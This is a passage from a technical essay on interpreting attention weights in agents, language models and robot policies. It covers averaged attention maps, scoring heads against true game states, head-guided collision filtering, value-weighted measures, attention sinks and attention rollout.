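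The geometric part also varies more than its name suggests, as the 0.770 indicates. In one head of Leela-CF, the version built for the Leela engine, this part covers many kinds of piece movement early in the game and mainly king moves late in the game. Averaging over whole games would blend the two into a map that the head may never produce.

### Rovers and towers

An older study, *Actor-Attention-Critic for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Iqbal and Sha, 2019), tested uniform attention in agents directly. It trained groups of simulated agents, each with its own policy. During training, a second network called the critic estimates each agent's return, using attention with four heads to gather information about the other agents. The policies do not use this attention, so its weights show whose information helps to predict an agent's return, which is not necessarily what the agent responds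 to when it acts.

In the Rover-Tower task, four rovers have to reach destinations they cannot see. Each rover is paired with one of four towers. The tower can see its rover and the rover's destination, and sends the rover one of five signals. The pairs change at random every episode. In another task, six hunters collect treasure and bring it to two banks, and the group shares most of the reward.

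Iqbal and Sha plotted the entropy of each head over training. The rovers came to use different combinations of the four heads, while the treasure hunters all used them in much the same way. Entropy cannot show whether a rover attends to its own tower or to the same tower in every episode, but a second set of plots does. When Iqbal and Sha changed the tower paired with one rover, the rover's attention followed the pairing, with almost no weight on the other rovers. In the terms used above, the map is specific to the relation "my tower". If its columns were labelled tower 1 to tower 4, it would look different from episode to episode.

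They also trained a version in which the critic has to give every other agent the same weight, 1/7 in a group of eight. This version did about as well as learned attention on the treasure task. On a third task, where the agents spread out to cover landmarks, it scored −1.76 against −1.74, well within the error of 0.05. On Rover-Tower it did poorly. So on two of the three tasks the ability to single out particular agents made no clear difference, and any structure in the learned maps there is weak evidence that the task requires it. (A network trained with attention could still have come to depend on such structure. The comparison shows only that another network can do without it.)

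The failure on Rover-Tower occurs because uniform attention gathers the same mixture whatever the query, so the mixture has to preserve the answer to every possible query. *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test* (2026) makes this precise for an idealized lookup task, in which a query asks for one of 2ᵐ table entries, each +1 or −1. With uniform attention, the vectors must grow roughly exponentially with m. A head whose weights depend on the query can fetch the one entry it needs, and vectors of m + 2 numbers are enough, or 12 numbers for 1,024 entries.

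In agents that follow instructions, attention also does not have to depend on the goal. León, Shanahan and Belardinelli (2021), in *In a Nutshell, the Human Asked for This*, trained agents in grid worlds on instructions such as avoiding grass until they reach an axe. One variant used the attention network of Zambaldi and colleagues, and another used the PrediNet. Their design splits the agent's network into two streams and hides the instruction from one of them. They call the resulting representation of the state "generic", meaning only that it does not depend on the task. Any attention weights in that stream are the same for every instruction given the same view, but they can still differ between scenes and between attending entities.

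With unfamiliar objects on large maps, León and colleagues' best design scored 61.8 with the instruction hidden from one stream and 44.4 when both streams received it, on a scale where 100 is the best single run. They measured only rewards and did not examine attention maps, so the result is evidence that it can help to have processing that ignores the goal, but it does not show whether the heads link particular objects.

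### Replacing the weights with their average

The measures so far describe weights. To find out how much a network depends on the changes in them, Hassid and colleagues replaced each head's map with its average:

C = (1/n) Σₓ A(x)

where x runs over n input texts. The head then uses C for every input. It still gathers value vectors, and these still depend on the input, but the shares no longer do. Hassid and colleagues did this in six language models and trained a small classifier on top of each altered network for each of six tasks. With every map fixed, performance fell by 8% on average. Fixing only half of the maps cost little or nothing, if one chose the right half. The better models lost more.

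For one model, RoBERTa-base, they also tried setting all the weights to zero, which removes the heads' contributions altogether. The scores for five of the tasks were:

| Task | Original weights | Average weights | Zero weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tagging parts of speech | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.87 |
| Finding names | 0.92 | 0.89 | 0.57 |
| Judging sentiment | 0.91 | 0.87 | 0.80 |
| Judging whether one sentence follows from another | 0.78 | 0.69 | 0.66 |
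| Judging whether a sentence is grammatical | 0.47 | 0.31 | 0.09 |

The difference between the right and middle columns is what fixed attention contributes, and the difference between the middle and left columns is what the network gains by adapting the weights to the input. For finding names, removing attention lowers the score by 0.35 points and fixed weights recover 0.32 of them, so a head with the same map for every text is clearly useful there. For judging whether one sentence follows from another, fixed weights recover only 0.03 of the 0.12 points lost, perhaps because that task requires comparing particular words whose positions vary.

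The half of the maps that could be held constant with little loss in performance could lead to the opposite mistake. Someone who printed those maps for a few sentences might have seen weights that change with the text and based an explanation on those changes, although the tasks hardly depended on them.

Li and colleagues obtained a similar result while trying to reduce the computation needed for training. Halfway through training a small language model, they fixed the maps of the quarter of heads with the lowest variance. This raised the model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, by 0.77%. Fixing randomly chosen heads instead nearly doubled the increase. Fixing half of the heads raised perplexity by 2.5%, while removing the same heads raised it by 3.0%, so the low-variance heads were useful. Another method, which removes the heads whose outputs have the least effect on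 the model's errors, did better than either. Li and colleagues conclude that low variance identifies heads whose weights can be fixed, but does not provide a general ranking of heads to remove.

Fixing some heads did not hurt performance even on a task that resembles matching keys with locks, in which models had to recall values paired with earlier keys in a list. After training on lists of 8 pairs, the model with a quarter of its heads fixed got 54.4% right on lists of 64 pairs, while the ordinary model and two pruned models got between 26% and 29%. The other three quarters of the heads could still adapt their weights to the list, so this does not show that fixed weights can do the matching on their own.

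The timing of the replacement matters a good deal. Li and colleagues found that performance fell by about 0.7% when they fixed the maps between a quarter and 60% of the way through training, and by 8.2% when they did it at the end. A network can adjust to its fixed heads only if it keeps training. Adler and colleagues replaced every head with its type average at different points in the training of three language models. Early in training, this did not change how well the models predicted text. It started to worsen their predictions around the time they began to pick up patterns from the current text. Similarly, the maps in an agent's early checkpoints may differ between objects but respond to nothing in the current scene except what the objects are.

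For a finished agent, a drop after the replacement could therefore mean either that the agent needs the weights that respond to the state or that the average is a mixture it never met in training. Using cell labels makes this ambiguity worse. The average of Head 1 over the two levels above then gives 0.4 to the cell where the player stands and 0.4 to a cell that holds a wall. The agent might fail with this map even though the head does the same thing in every level. Anyone testing an agent that works from pictures would need to average by object, then place the averages on the cells where the objects stand in each new state.

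Even then, averaging by object may not remove the pairing being tested. Key A attends to lock A in every level, so replacing Head 2 with its average by object would leave the agent's play unchanged, however much it relied on the pairing. A control used by Adler and colleagues suits this case better. They replaced every row of the average map with the mean of all rows, so that each attending type got the same mixture. This made their predictions of how token representations develop from layer to layer clearly worse. In Head 2, both keys would get the row (0.1, 0.4, 0.4, 0.1), which keeps the attention on locks but removes the information about which lock belongs to which key. If the player then started walking to the wrong locks, the agent would depend on the pairing in that head. If it kept choosing correctly, the agent either doesn't use the pairing or gets the same information from somewhere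 else.

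## From one picture to thousands of games: scoring a head against the true state

The measures so far show whether a head's attention changes between states or between attending entities, but not what the attention follows. To find that out, researchers usually pick one episode, print the attention maps at a few moments and describe what the agent seems to attend to.

### Two skirmishes in StarCraft

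*STAIRS-Former* (Jeon, Cho and Sung, 2026) describes two such episodes. Its network controls units in small StarCraft battles and learned from recorded games. In the 3m battle, three marines fight three enemy marines. Each marine chooses its own actions, and its network represents eight entities: the marine itself, its two allies, the three enemies, and two memory entities, one for recent steps and one for a longer stretch.

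In the first episode, every marine starts by attending mostly to itself. By step 4, marines 0 and 2 have met enemy units and attend to them. At step 8, all three marines attend to enemies, and marines 1 and 2 also attend to marine 0, which is weak by then. Jeon and colleagues explain this as attention "to protect the weakened ally". One step later, marine 0 has retreated and attends to its memory entities, which they interpret as the marine deciding whether to counterattack or withdraw.

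The second episode runs the same way until step 4. At step 8, all three marines attend to enemy 2, which soon dies. Marine 0 again has the lowest health, but this time it keeps fighting and dies at step 12. Jeon and colleagues call this strategy focus fire and describe the survivors' attention to their memory entities as a period of reassessment.

The maps do seem to respond to the battle, since attention moves to enemies when they appear. The rest of the interpretation is much less certain. Marine 0 was weak at step 8, but it was also one of the first two marines to meet the enemy, so it may have been the ally closest to the fighting or the one whose state had changed most. Attention to weakness, closeness to the fighting or change in state would look the same in that frame. The attention to memory entities also has a simpler possible explanation. If a retreating marine loses sight of the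 enemies, the weight it gave them has to go to other entities.

The story also fits opposite outcomes. The maps are said to show protection when the weak marine retreats and focus fire when it stays and dies, so it's hard to say what map would have counted against the story.

Jeon and colleagues also published attention maps averaged over whole episodes, which focus less clearly on important entities. They attribute this to averaging over all time steps, which does flatten the map of a head that keeps changing its target. But the averages would look just as flat if the printed moments were unusually clear, so they don't show whether those moments are typical.

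Winning doesn't show that the agent needs sharp attention either. HiSSD, an earlier method that Jeon and colleagues used for comparison, has nearly uniform maps in 3m. After training on expert games, it won 100% of its 3m battles, against 99.4% for STAIRS-Former. With weaker training data, STAIRS-Former won 85.6% and HiSSD 67.5%, but the two networks also differ in depth, memory and training, so their maps may not explain the gap.

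Such a story can be turned into a testable prediction. If marines attend to weak allies, then whenever both allies are alive, a marine should give more weight to the one with less health. Random guessing would pick the weaker ally half the time. A rule that always picks the nearer ally might do better, so the informative steps are those on which the weaker ally is farther away. Counting how often the prediction holds on those steps over a few thousand battles requires only the saved weights, positions and health values.

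### The hidden general

Straka and colleagues made a similar count for their Generals.io agent. Most of its heads had no clean interpretation, and many seemed to change function when the game entered a new phase, such as at the first contact with an enemy unit or the first capture of a castle, a cell that produces units. So a label that fits a head in the opening may be wrong 50 turns later.

The exception was head 4 of layer 5, counting both from zero. The relevant row belongs to the value token, a pooling token for the agent's estimate of its chance of winning. The columns are the map's 64 patches, each 3×3 cells, arranged in an 8×8 grid.

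In the game they illustrate, the row's attention forms a broad band on turn 1. This fits the map generator's rule that the two generals must be at least 17 steps apart. On turn 44, after first contact, the attention covers about a third of the map, with three prominent candidates. By turn 55 it has concentrated around one of them, although the agent has seen no more of the opponent. Straka and colleagues suggest that the absence of an attack counts against the closer candidates, since an opponent based there could have arrived by now. On turn 233 the agent has seen the general, and the attention is on the general's patch.

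So far, this is the same kind of evidence as in the StarCraft example. But the simulator stores the general's true position on every turn, even when it is hidden, so Straka and colleagues could check this interpretation on 2,048 games that the agent played against itself, about 1.5 million turns. On each turn, they found the patch with the largest weight (the peak) and compared its position with the general's patch, counting a diagonal step as a distance of one.

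| Phase | Peak on the general's patch | Peak within one patch | Average distance in patches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before contact | 3% | 23% | 3.1 |
| After contact, general unseen | 32% | 79% | 1.1 |
| General revealed | 94% | 99% | 0.1 |
| Uniformly random guess | 1.6% | 12% | |

The random figures follow from the grid. One patch in 64 is 1.6%. Counting itself, an interior patch has nine patches within one step, an edge patch has six, and a corner patch has four. The average over the grid is 7.6, which is 12% of 64.

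### What each phase can show

The 94% looks like the most impressive number in the table, but it is the least informative, because once the agent has seen a general, one of its input channels marks that cell for the rest of the game. The head only has to find the mark and tell the opponent's general from the agent's own, which the same channel also marks. The result is a useful check that the head has something to do with generals, but it is not evidence that the agent can work out where a hidden general is.

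The figures before contact are weak for a different reason. They are about twice the random ones, but a random guess ignores the 17-step rule. On a 23×23 board without mountains, if a player's general is in a corner, 376 of the 529 cells are at least 17 steps away. A guess at any patch wholly among those cells is right 9 times in 376, or 2.4%. If the general is in the centre, only 84 cells qualify, and the same guess is right 11% of the time. Mountains lower these figures somewhat, because they lengthen the routes and so let more cells qualify. A player who knows only the rule and its own position would thus do about as well as the head's 3%, or better.

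The middle row is the real test because the general is hidden. The peak is still on the right patch 20 times as often as a random guess, so something in the network clearly carries information about where the general is likely to be.

The random guess is too weak a baseline to show how much inference this takes. Contact with the opponent reveals a lot about where its general is, because the opponent's territory grows outward from the general and the agent has an input channel that marks every cell where it has ever seen an enemy. A simple rule could draw a line from the agent's own base through the place of first contact and guess an unseen patch beyond it that is far enough away. If this rule came within one patch on 75% of turns, the head's 79% would be unremarkable, but if it did so on only 40%, the head would have to be combining more evidence than the rule does.

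Straka and colleagues compare the head only with a random guess, but a much stronger baseline already exists. Human.exe, the best of the hand-written Generals.io bots, tracks armies that vanish into the fog and infers the general's location from scoreboard changes and the places where armies reappear. The agent won all 13 rated games against this bot. Running the bot's inference on the same 1.5 million turns would show whether the head does better than explicit rules.

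Such a comparison is most useful on turns where a rule is wrong. Castles produce units just as generals do, so the opponent's armies may come from a castle far from its general. If the peak stays near the general in those games, the head follows the general. If the peak moves to the castle, a better label for the head would be "where the enemy's armies come from".

The same goes for the explanation of turn 55. Straka and colleagues report that the peak gets more accurate with time since contact, as it should if the agent learns from the absence of an attack. But the agent usually also explores more of the map in that time. One could separate the two explanations by counting only stretches in which the agent sees no new cells.

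The 1.5 million turns are far from independent, because the peak can stay on one patch for dozens of turns in a row. Averaging over turns also gives long games more influence than short ones. Computing a rate for each game and then averaging those rates would give every game equal weight and allow a valid error bar, which would be small with 2,048 games.

Scoring only the peak also ignores the rest of the row. Straka and colleagues describe the pattern as consistent with a "learned belief" about the general's location, and a belief assigns a probability to every patch. If the weights represent such a belief, then after they are rescaled to sum to 1 over the 64 patches, patches with a weight of 0.3 should hold the general about 30% of the time. A head could fail this test badly even with its peak in the right place. Its weights would then show which patch is most likely, but not how likely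 it is.

### The best of 56 heads

Straka and colleagues also ranked all 56 heads by the average weight they give the general's patch, and head 4 of layer 5 came first. Some head comes first in any ranking, and its score is partly luck, to a degree that depends on the number of games.

Suppose that none of the 56 heads is related to the general, and each comes within one patch of it 12% of the time. A researcher looks at one turn from each of four games. Each head has a 0.6% chance of three or more hits. If the heads are independent, there is a 30% chance that at least one of them gets three or more hits, and a 99% chance that at least one gets two or more, which would be enough to look promising.

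With one turn from each of 2,048 games, a useless head's score has a standard error of 0.7 percentage points, and the best of 56 useless heads would typically score about 14%. Luck in choosing the best head therefore cannot explain a score of 79%. But the bias from that choice might matter for the head's score before contact or its lead over a good rule, because either could be much smaller.

The standard remedy is to choose the head on one set of games and report its score on another. Whole games should be assigned to one set or the other, because neighbouring turns of the same game are nearly identical. Any other options the researcher tries, such as different game phases or labels, should also be compared on the first set. Testing 56 heads in three phases of the game, with ten possible labels for each, makes 1,680 comparisons, even if only one appears in the paper.

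A head's rank also depends on which turns the average covers. If these include turns when the general is already visible, a head that merely finds the mark in the input can rank first. Ranking the heads only on turns when the general is not yet visible would avoid this.

None of these checks would settle the head's causal role, which Straka and colleagues leave open. The network computes its win estimate from the value token and its moves from the vectors of the map patches. In the one layer after this head, the patches can gather information from the value token, so the general's likely position could influence the moves. The agent could also use that position only to judge who is winning.

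### A collision filter built on one head

In *Your Model Already Knows*, Park, Zhang and colleagues (2026) put a head to practical use in π0.5, a vision-language-action model that takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs movements of a robot arm. With such a model, the arm may knock over objects between the gripper and its target. A safety filter can correct the movements, but it needs information about which object is the target, because it must let the gripper touch that one and keep it away from the others.

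To find a suitable head, Park and colleagues ran four episodes, one for each task in a group called Spatial. While the arm was reaching for an object, they measured every head's attention mass on that object, and afterwards on the place to put it. Head 3 of layer 12 scored highest, and they used it in all later experiments.

At each control step, their filter does the following:

1. It takes the head's attention from the action entities to the image patches and adds up the weights that fall on each object over a window of recent steps.
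2. It divides each sum by the object's area in the image, so that large objects do not win just by covering more patches.
3. It treats the top object as the target if its lead is large enough. Otherwise it treats everything as an obstacle.
4. It changes the planned movement as little as possible to keep the gripper clear of all obstacles, and stops the arm if it finds no safe movement.

Park and colleagues read the head in 0.8 milliseconds by recomputing the softmax over the patches of a single camera image. The weights sum to 1 over that image, so they show how the head divides its attention among the objects but not how much attention the image gets compared with other inputs, such as the instruction.

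They tested the filter in simulation, with 50 episodes per task, and compared it with the policy without a filter and with a simpler filter that receives the obstacle's true position at the start of the episode and never updates it. The figures below are averages over the four groups of tasks.

| Obstacle | Filter | Episodes with a collision | Task completed without collision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Still, close to the target | None | 87.6% | 11.5% |
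| | Fixed obstacle | 17.8% | 63.1% |
| | Head-guided | 23.6% | 59.9% |
| Still, in the arm's path | None | 77.0% | 20.0% |
| | Fixed obstacle | 23.9% | 55.6% |
| | Head-guided | 31.3% | 53.8% |
| Moving | None | 76.3% | 21.4% |
| | Fixed obstacle | 70.8% | 25.5% |
| | Head-guided | 26.9% | 55.8% |

With moving obstacles, the head-guided filter cuts collisions by 44 percentage points compared with the fixed filter. Most of that advantage probably has nothing to do with attention, because the head-guided filter also tracks where every object is, while the fixed filter keeps avoiding a spot the obstacle has left. The comparison therefore doesn't isolate the effect of attention.

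The tests with still obstacles give better evidence about the head, because tracking matters less there. A filter that treated the obstacle as the target would let the gripper hit it, and one that treated the target as an obstacle would prevent the grasp. The head-guided filter comes within a few points of a filter given the correct object to avoid, so the head must pick a suitable object much of the time. Three of the four groups of tasks were not used to choose the head, so this is a fair held-out test even though the sample used to choose it was tiny.

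The weakest results come from the group with the longest tasks, where the target changes along the way and reading the head at every step should help most. With a still obstacle in the arm's path, the head-guided filter completed 24.0% of these tasks without a collision, compared with 42.5% for the fixed filter. Part of the gap may be because the head-guided filter treats everything except the target as an obstacle, so it has more objects to avoid.

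One could measure what the head contributes by keeping the tracker and changing only how the filter picks the target. A simple rule could pick the object nearest to the gripper, or the one the gripper is moving towards. Such a rule would often pick the wrong object when an obstacle is right next to the target, so a head that did better in those cases would be useful. Another comparison would use a randomly chosen head, a control that also matters for interventions. The simulator could also supply the true target at every step, which would show how many of the remaining collisions happen because the head picks the wrong object. Park and colleagues report none of these comparisons, and they list other causes of collisions, such as tracking errors and the robot's unprotected elbow.

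They do report a second test of the head, on 80 of the long episodes in which the filter did not use its attention. The robot succeeded in 44 of them. Early in the episode, the density of attention on the target separated successes from failures with an AUC of 0.89. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen success has a higher score than a randomly chosen failure, so 0.5 is chance. The AUC was only 0.55 for attention on the destination, which is irrelevant at that stage.

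This makes it unlikely that the score just reflects how concentrated the attention is, although concentration alone was somewhat predictive (0.76). It is weaker evidence that the attention helps the robot succeed, because an arm that starts off in the wrong direction could cause both the low attention on the target and the failure. The gripper's distance from the target might then predict the outcome equally well.

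### The object named and the object approached

Park and colleagues conclude that the head is specific to the "commanded object". In most of their episodes, the object in the instruction is presumably also the one the arm goes to, so a head that follows either gets the same score. The filter works as long as the head follows the object the arm goes to, but a claim that the head links words to objects requires evidence that it follows the object in the instruction.

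π0.5 does not always do as it is told. Shi, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *VLA-Trace*, replaced the target's name in the instruction with that of another object and found that this did not reliably redirect the robot. Some edits had a large effect, such as changing "moka pot" to "frypan", which lowered success from 75% to 30%, while others made little difference. The policy often stuck to what it had learned to do in that scene. A head could therefore score well by following the object that the robot usually picks up there.

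Shi and colleagues also show that the choice of score can change which policy ranks higher. They averaged the attention from actions to image patches in two robot policies, π0.5 and OpenVLA, and compared it with the area covered by the robot and the task-relevant objects. π0.5 put more of its attention mass on that area than OpenVLA did, 0.63 against 0.59. But its single most attended patch lay there on only 63% of steps, against 96% for OpenVLA.

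Keeping the scene the same and changing only the instruction would separate attention to the named object from attention to the habitual one. *APT* (2026), which presents a way of training robot policies to follow instructions better, did this with four objects in one scene. In the maps it shows, the trained model's attention concentrates more around the named object than the original vision-language model's does. These are a few examples, judged by eye, so they have the same weakness as the StarCraft maps.

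*APT* also counted how often a robot followed the instruction, separately from whether it completed the task. In the group of tests with the largest difference, the new policy followed the instruction in 82% of cases and π0.5 in 62%. The 38% of episodes in which π0.5 did not follow the instruction are the ones on which to score a target head, because the head's top object can then match what the robot did or what the instruction said, but usually not both.

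## What an attention weight leaves out

When the robot policy π0.5 stops following its instruction, its attention to the instruction hardly changes. In *Escaping the instruction black hole of vision-language-action policies via optimal-transport wormholes*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) ran simulated episodes in which π0.5 had to fetch one of two identical bowls. As the arm moved, they computed how the planned movement would change if the instruction named the other bowl. The plan shifted by 93% of the amount needed at the start, but by only 1% twenty steps later. Over those steps, the attention mass on the instruction stayed between 92% and 120% of its initial value.

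An attention weight only scales a value vector, so a large weight can have little effect and a small one can have a large effect. The network's output also depends on what earlier layers have mixed into that vector and on everything the network computes without attention.

### Weight times value

Suppose an entity gives a weight of 0.8 to a second entity, whose value vector has length 0.1, and a weight of 0.2 to a third, whose value vector has length 2. The second entity adds a vector of length 0.08, and the third adds one of length 0.4, which is five times as long even though the third entity's weight is a quarter as large.

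Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, turned this into a measure. They wrote the output of a head for entity i as

yᵢ = Σⱼ αᵢⱼ f(xⱼ), with f(x) = (xW_V + b_V)W_O

Here αᵢⱼ is the attention weight, W_V and b_V turn an entity's vector x into its value vector, and W_O converts the value vector into the form the head adds to entity i. Entity j therefore contributes a single vector to entity i, of length ‖αᵢⱼ f(xⱼ)‖.

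They applied the measure to BERT, a language model that reads a whole passage at once, on 992 pairs of Wikipedia paragraphs. The length of f(x) typically varied by about 22% around the average for its head, but in the most variable head it ranged from 0.96 to 12.66. Earlier studies had found that many heads put much of their weight on the marker that separates two paragraphs. By the new measure, this marker contributed little, because heads that gave it large weights also gave it short vectors (rank correlation −0.69). For ordinary words the correlation was only −0.06, so short vectors did not systematically offset large weights.

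The measure needs no retraining, and for many agents it would take only a few more lines of code than saving the weights. It is harder to apply to the agent of Zambaldi and colleagues, because the small MLP after the heads produces a result that is no longer a sum with one part per entity. One can still multiply the weights by the lengths of the value vectors, but this only describes what enters the MLP.

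Length can also mislead. Two long contributions in opposite directions cancel out. A more common problem may be that value vectors share a component. If every value vector is a shared part c plus an individual part uⱼ, then, because the weights sum to 1,

Σⱼ αⱼ(c + uⱼ) = c + Σⱼ αⱼuⱼ

and the attending entity receives c in full, whatever the weights are. Suppose two locks have the value vectors (10, 1) and (10, −1). Each has a length of about 10, so whichever lock gets the weight seems to contribute a great deal. But moving all the weight from one lock to the other changes the output by only 2. Subtracting the average value vector before measuring lengths removes this effect.

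How much a contribution matters also depends on the length of the vector it is added to. Adding a vector of length 0.4 to an entity's old vector changes it a lot if the old vector has length 0.5, and very little if it has length 10. In *Incorporating Residual and Normalization Layers into Analysis of Masked Language Models*, Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2021) therefore extended the measure to include the residual connection and layer normalization. They found that mixing between words through attention affects the vectors less than people had assumed. This would help explain why Hassid and colleagues could hold half of a model's attention maps constant with little loss in performance.

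### Why a head needs a sink

Softmax makes attention sinks more likely because the weights in each row must sum to 1 even when there is no useful information to gather.

Suppose a head links keys to their locks, and the lock for one key is missing from a scene with 100 entities. If the head scores every entity equally, the key receives the average of 100 unrelated value vectors. The head could avoid this by making all value vectors close to zero, but then it could not pass on information about the lock when it is present. A better solution is for one entity to act as a sink, with a fairly high score for every query and a value vector close to zero. If the sink scores 8 and the other 99 entities score 0, the sink gets a weight of 0.97, but the key's vector hardly changes because the sink's value vector is so small. If the matching lock is present and scores 12, the lock gets a weight of 0.98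 and the sink's weight falls to 0.02.

Ran-Milo (2026), in *Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers*, proved that some tasks force a softmax network to form an attention sink. In the proof's example, a network must output the average of the preceding vectors when a trigger appears in a sequence, and zero at every other position. At every position without a trigger, any network with one softmax attention layer that does this almost perfectly must put nearly all its weight on the marker that starts the sequence. If it gave ordinary entities substantial weight there, their value vectors would have to be close to zero to keep the output at zero, and the network could not return their average at the trigger. In networks with several layers, the theorem guarantees a sink in at least one layer and at one position. ReLU attention, which does not force the weights to sum to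 1, solves the task with no weight on the start marker.

Ran-Milo also describes a head in the language model Llama 2-7B that attends to varied tokens in computer code but almost only to the first token in Wikipedia text. Someone who recorded its attention maps only on Wikipedia text would miss what it does on code. Similarly, an agent's head that matches keys with locks could show no sign of doing so in states where no lock is left to match, so the recorded states should include some with unmatched locks.

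A second explanation for sinks is compatible with this one. In *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?*, Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025) argue that sinks protect language models from over-mixing. Each attention layer blends the tokens' vectors, and a sink limits how much they blend.

### Sinks in language and vision models

In *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models*, Gu, Pang and colleagues (2024) counted the heads in which the first token receives more than 0.3 of the attention weight on average. They found this sink in 99% of heads in LLaMA3-8B and 77% in GPT2-XL. With random tokens as input, the share in LLaMA3-8B was still 91%, so the sink does not depend on meaningful text. The first token's value vector is much shorter than those of other tokens. Its key vector is also short, but its direction is close enough to that of most queries to produce high scores. No sinks appeared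 when the researchers trained models of up to 1 billion parameters with attention weights that need not sum to 1.

*Attention Sink in Transformers* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) surveys more than 200 studies and reports sinks in nearly every type of transformer it covers. In image models, sinks usually fall on plain background patches. Models can depend on sinks even though sinks carry little information. Removing 3 of the 6,144 specialized subnetworks in one language model collapsed its sinks and made its text repetitive and uninformative, although the removed subnetworks may also have had other functions.

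Vision-language models, which answer questions about images, can have sinks in both the text and the image. Zhang, Martin and colleagues (2026) examined ten of these models in *Attention Sinks in VLMs Are Borrowed, Not Seen*. They counted an image patch as a sink if it lay outside the object in the question and received at least 100 times the attention it would get if attention were spread evenly. In seven of the models, these patches received between a quarter and four fifths of all attention within the image.

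The key vectors of these patches pointed in nearly the same direction as that of the text sink. When Zhang and colleagues removed the component in that direction from the patches' keys in four of the models, the attention weight returned to the text sink and accuracy changed by no more than three percentage points. The patches had held 29–77% of the attention within the image but contributed only 3–16% of the length of the attention output.

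Before the edit, the most attended patch never lay on the object in the question. Afterwards, it did in 16–72% of images, depending on the model. The object had not gained any weight, but the sinks no longer outranked it. Sinks could also distort the results when researchers score a head by its single largest weight, as Straka and colleagues did in Generals.io. A head would score zero even if it gave the right object more weight than everything except a sink.

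However, not every patch that looks like a sink can be deleted safely. In most layers of the Gemma-4 models, tokens can attend only to nearby tokens, and the question is too far from the text sink to attend to it. A few image patches receive that attention instead, but these have value vectors of ordinary length and dominate the output of their layers. Removing them considerably changed the answers of one Gemma-4 model.

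Sinks can also affect some layers more than others. *SAGE* (2026) shows the attention maps of a vision-language model for three prompts. The early and final layers concentrate on nearly the same parts of the image each time, while the middle layers' attention changes with the prompt. A map averaged over all layers would mix the two patterns.

### A sink and a false sink in a robot policy

π0.5 plans 50 actions at a time, and each planned action is an entity that can attend to the others. *VLA Knows Its Limits* (2026) reported that the first and last actions attract a lot of attention, called them "radial action sinks", and used them to decide how many actions the robot should carry out before planning again.

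*Beyond the Sink Interpretation* (Zheng, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested whether these two actions are sinks. The two actions together received 5.4% of the attention among the 50 actions, only slightly more than the 4.0% they would receive if attention were uniform. The lengths of their value vectors were within 4% of the average. The extra weight came from the policy's position encoding, which rotates each query and key by an angle that depends on its place in the sequence. When Zheng and colleagues gave the extreme positions to two actions in the middle, the extra weight in the first layer moved to those actions, although their content had not changed.

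They then edited value vectors in all layers and ran 250 episodes for each edit. To replace a vector, they gave it the direction it had in another episode. For the start marker, they also copied the length. Without edits, the policy succeeded in 43–46% of episodes.

| Edited entities | Edit | Change in success (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| First and last action | Value set to zero | +2.8 |
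| | Value replaced | −3.2 to −7.2 |
| Third and fourth action | Value replaced | −28.4 |
| Start marker of the input | Value set to zero | +13.2 and +6.0 (two runs) |
| | Value replaced | 0.0 |

The first and last actions get extra weight, but success depends much more on the third and fourth. The comparison is slightly uneven because the robot carries out only the first five actions of each plan, so it never performs the last one. But it does perform the first, and damaging the first and last actions together reduced success relatively little.

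The start marker comes much closer to a real sink. In the second layer, it gets 0.78 of the attention weight, while the whole instruction gets 0.112 and the images get 0.012. Its value vector has length 0.73, while the median lengths for the instruction and the images are 6.19 and 12.50. Multiplying the average weights by these lengths gives roughly 0.57 for the marker, 0.69 for the instruction and 0.15 for the images. By this estimate, the marker contributes slightly less than the instruction despite having seven times the weight. The figures for the instruction and the images are too high if the vectors within each group partly cancel.

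A contribution of 0.57 is still well above zero, and setting the marker's value to zero noticeably changed the planned actions. Replacing it with the marker's value from another episode barely changed them. The marker therefore adds almost the same vector in every scene, which affects the action but carries no information about the objects. Surprisingly, the robot succeeded more often without the marker, but the size of the gain is uncertain, since the confidence interval in the second run was +0.2 to +11.8 points.

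In Box-World, every object attends to the player in some heads, but the reason is ambiguous. One could resolve this by recording what the player contributes to a key's vector as the player walks around. If the contribution stays the same, the player serves as a sink or a constant. If it changes with the player's position, the head may be using that position.

### Tracing weights back through the layers

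By the last layer, the vector of one entity may contain information from many others. Suppose an agent has two attention layers and reads its action from a pooling token. In the last layer, the pooling token gives 0.9 of its weight to entity B and 0.1 to entity A. If B gave 0.6 of its own weight to A in the first layer, some of the information the pooling token takes from B originally came from A, so A may matter more than its last-layer weight suggests.

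Attention rollout, which Abnar and Zuidema introduced in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers* (2020), adds up these indirect paths. For each layer, it averages the weights over all heads into one table W and counts the residual connection as half of each vector:

Â = ½W + ½I

I is the table in which each entity has a weight of 1 on itself. Multiplying the tables of all layers, with the last layer's table on the left, gives the share of each final vector that comes from each input entity.

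In the example, suppose A and the pooling token attend only to themselves in the first layer, and B's remaining attention weight of 0.4 is on itself. After that layer, B's vector is 0.3 A and 0.7 B. In the last layer, the pooling token's new vector is the sum of 0.05 of A's vector, 0.45 of B's and 0.5 of its own. A's total share is therefore 0.05 + 0.45 × 0.3 = 0.185, and B's is 0.45 × 0.7 = 0.315.

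| Share of the pooling token's vector | A | B | Pooling token | A's part of the share held by A and B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw weights, last layer | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0 | 10% |
| Last layer with residual connection | 0.05 | 0.45 | 0.50 | 10% |
| Rollout through both layers | 0.185 | 0.315 | 0.50 | 37% |

The 37% figure assumes that the residual connection supplies half of B's vector in the first layer and attention the other half. If attention supplies a share λ instead, A's part is 10% + 54% × λ, which is 64% at λ = 1 and 15% at λ = 0.1. If mixing through attention is as weak here as Kobayashi and colleagues found in language models, λ = ½ may be too high. The right value could also differ between layers and entities.

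Abnar and Zuidema also proposed attention flow, which treats the weights in Â as pipe capacities and computes the largest flow from the final vector back to each entity. Here A can receive 0.05 directly and 0.3 through B, while B can receive 0.45, so A's share is 0.35 / 0.80, or 44%.

They blanked out each input token, measured how much a model's output changed, and found that both methods matched these changes better than raw weights did. *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization* (2020) criticizes this evaluation for using no benchmark that defines relevance independently of the network and for comparing the methods only with raw attention. The first objection seems weak if the aim is to learn what the network itself uses, since blanking out tokens is a reasonable test of that. The second is more serious because raw attention is a weak baseline.

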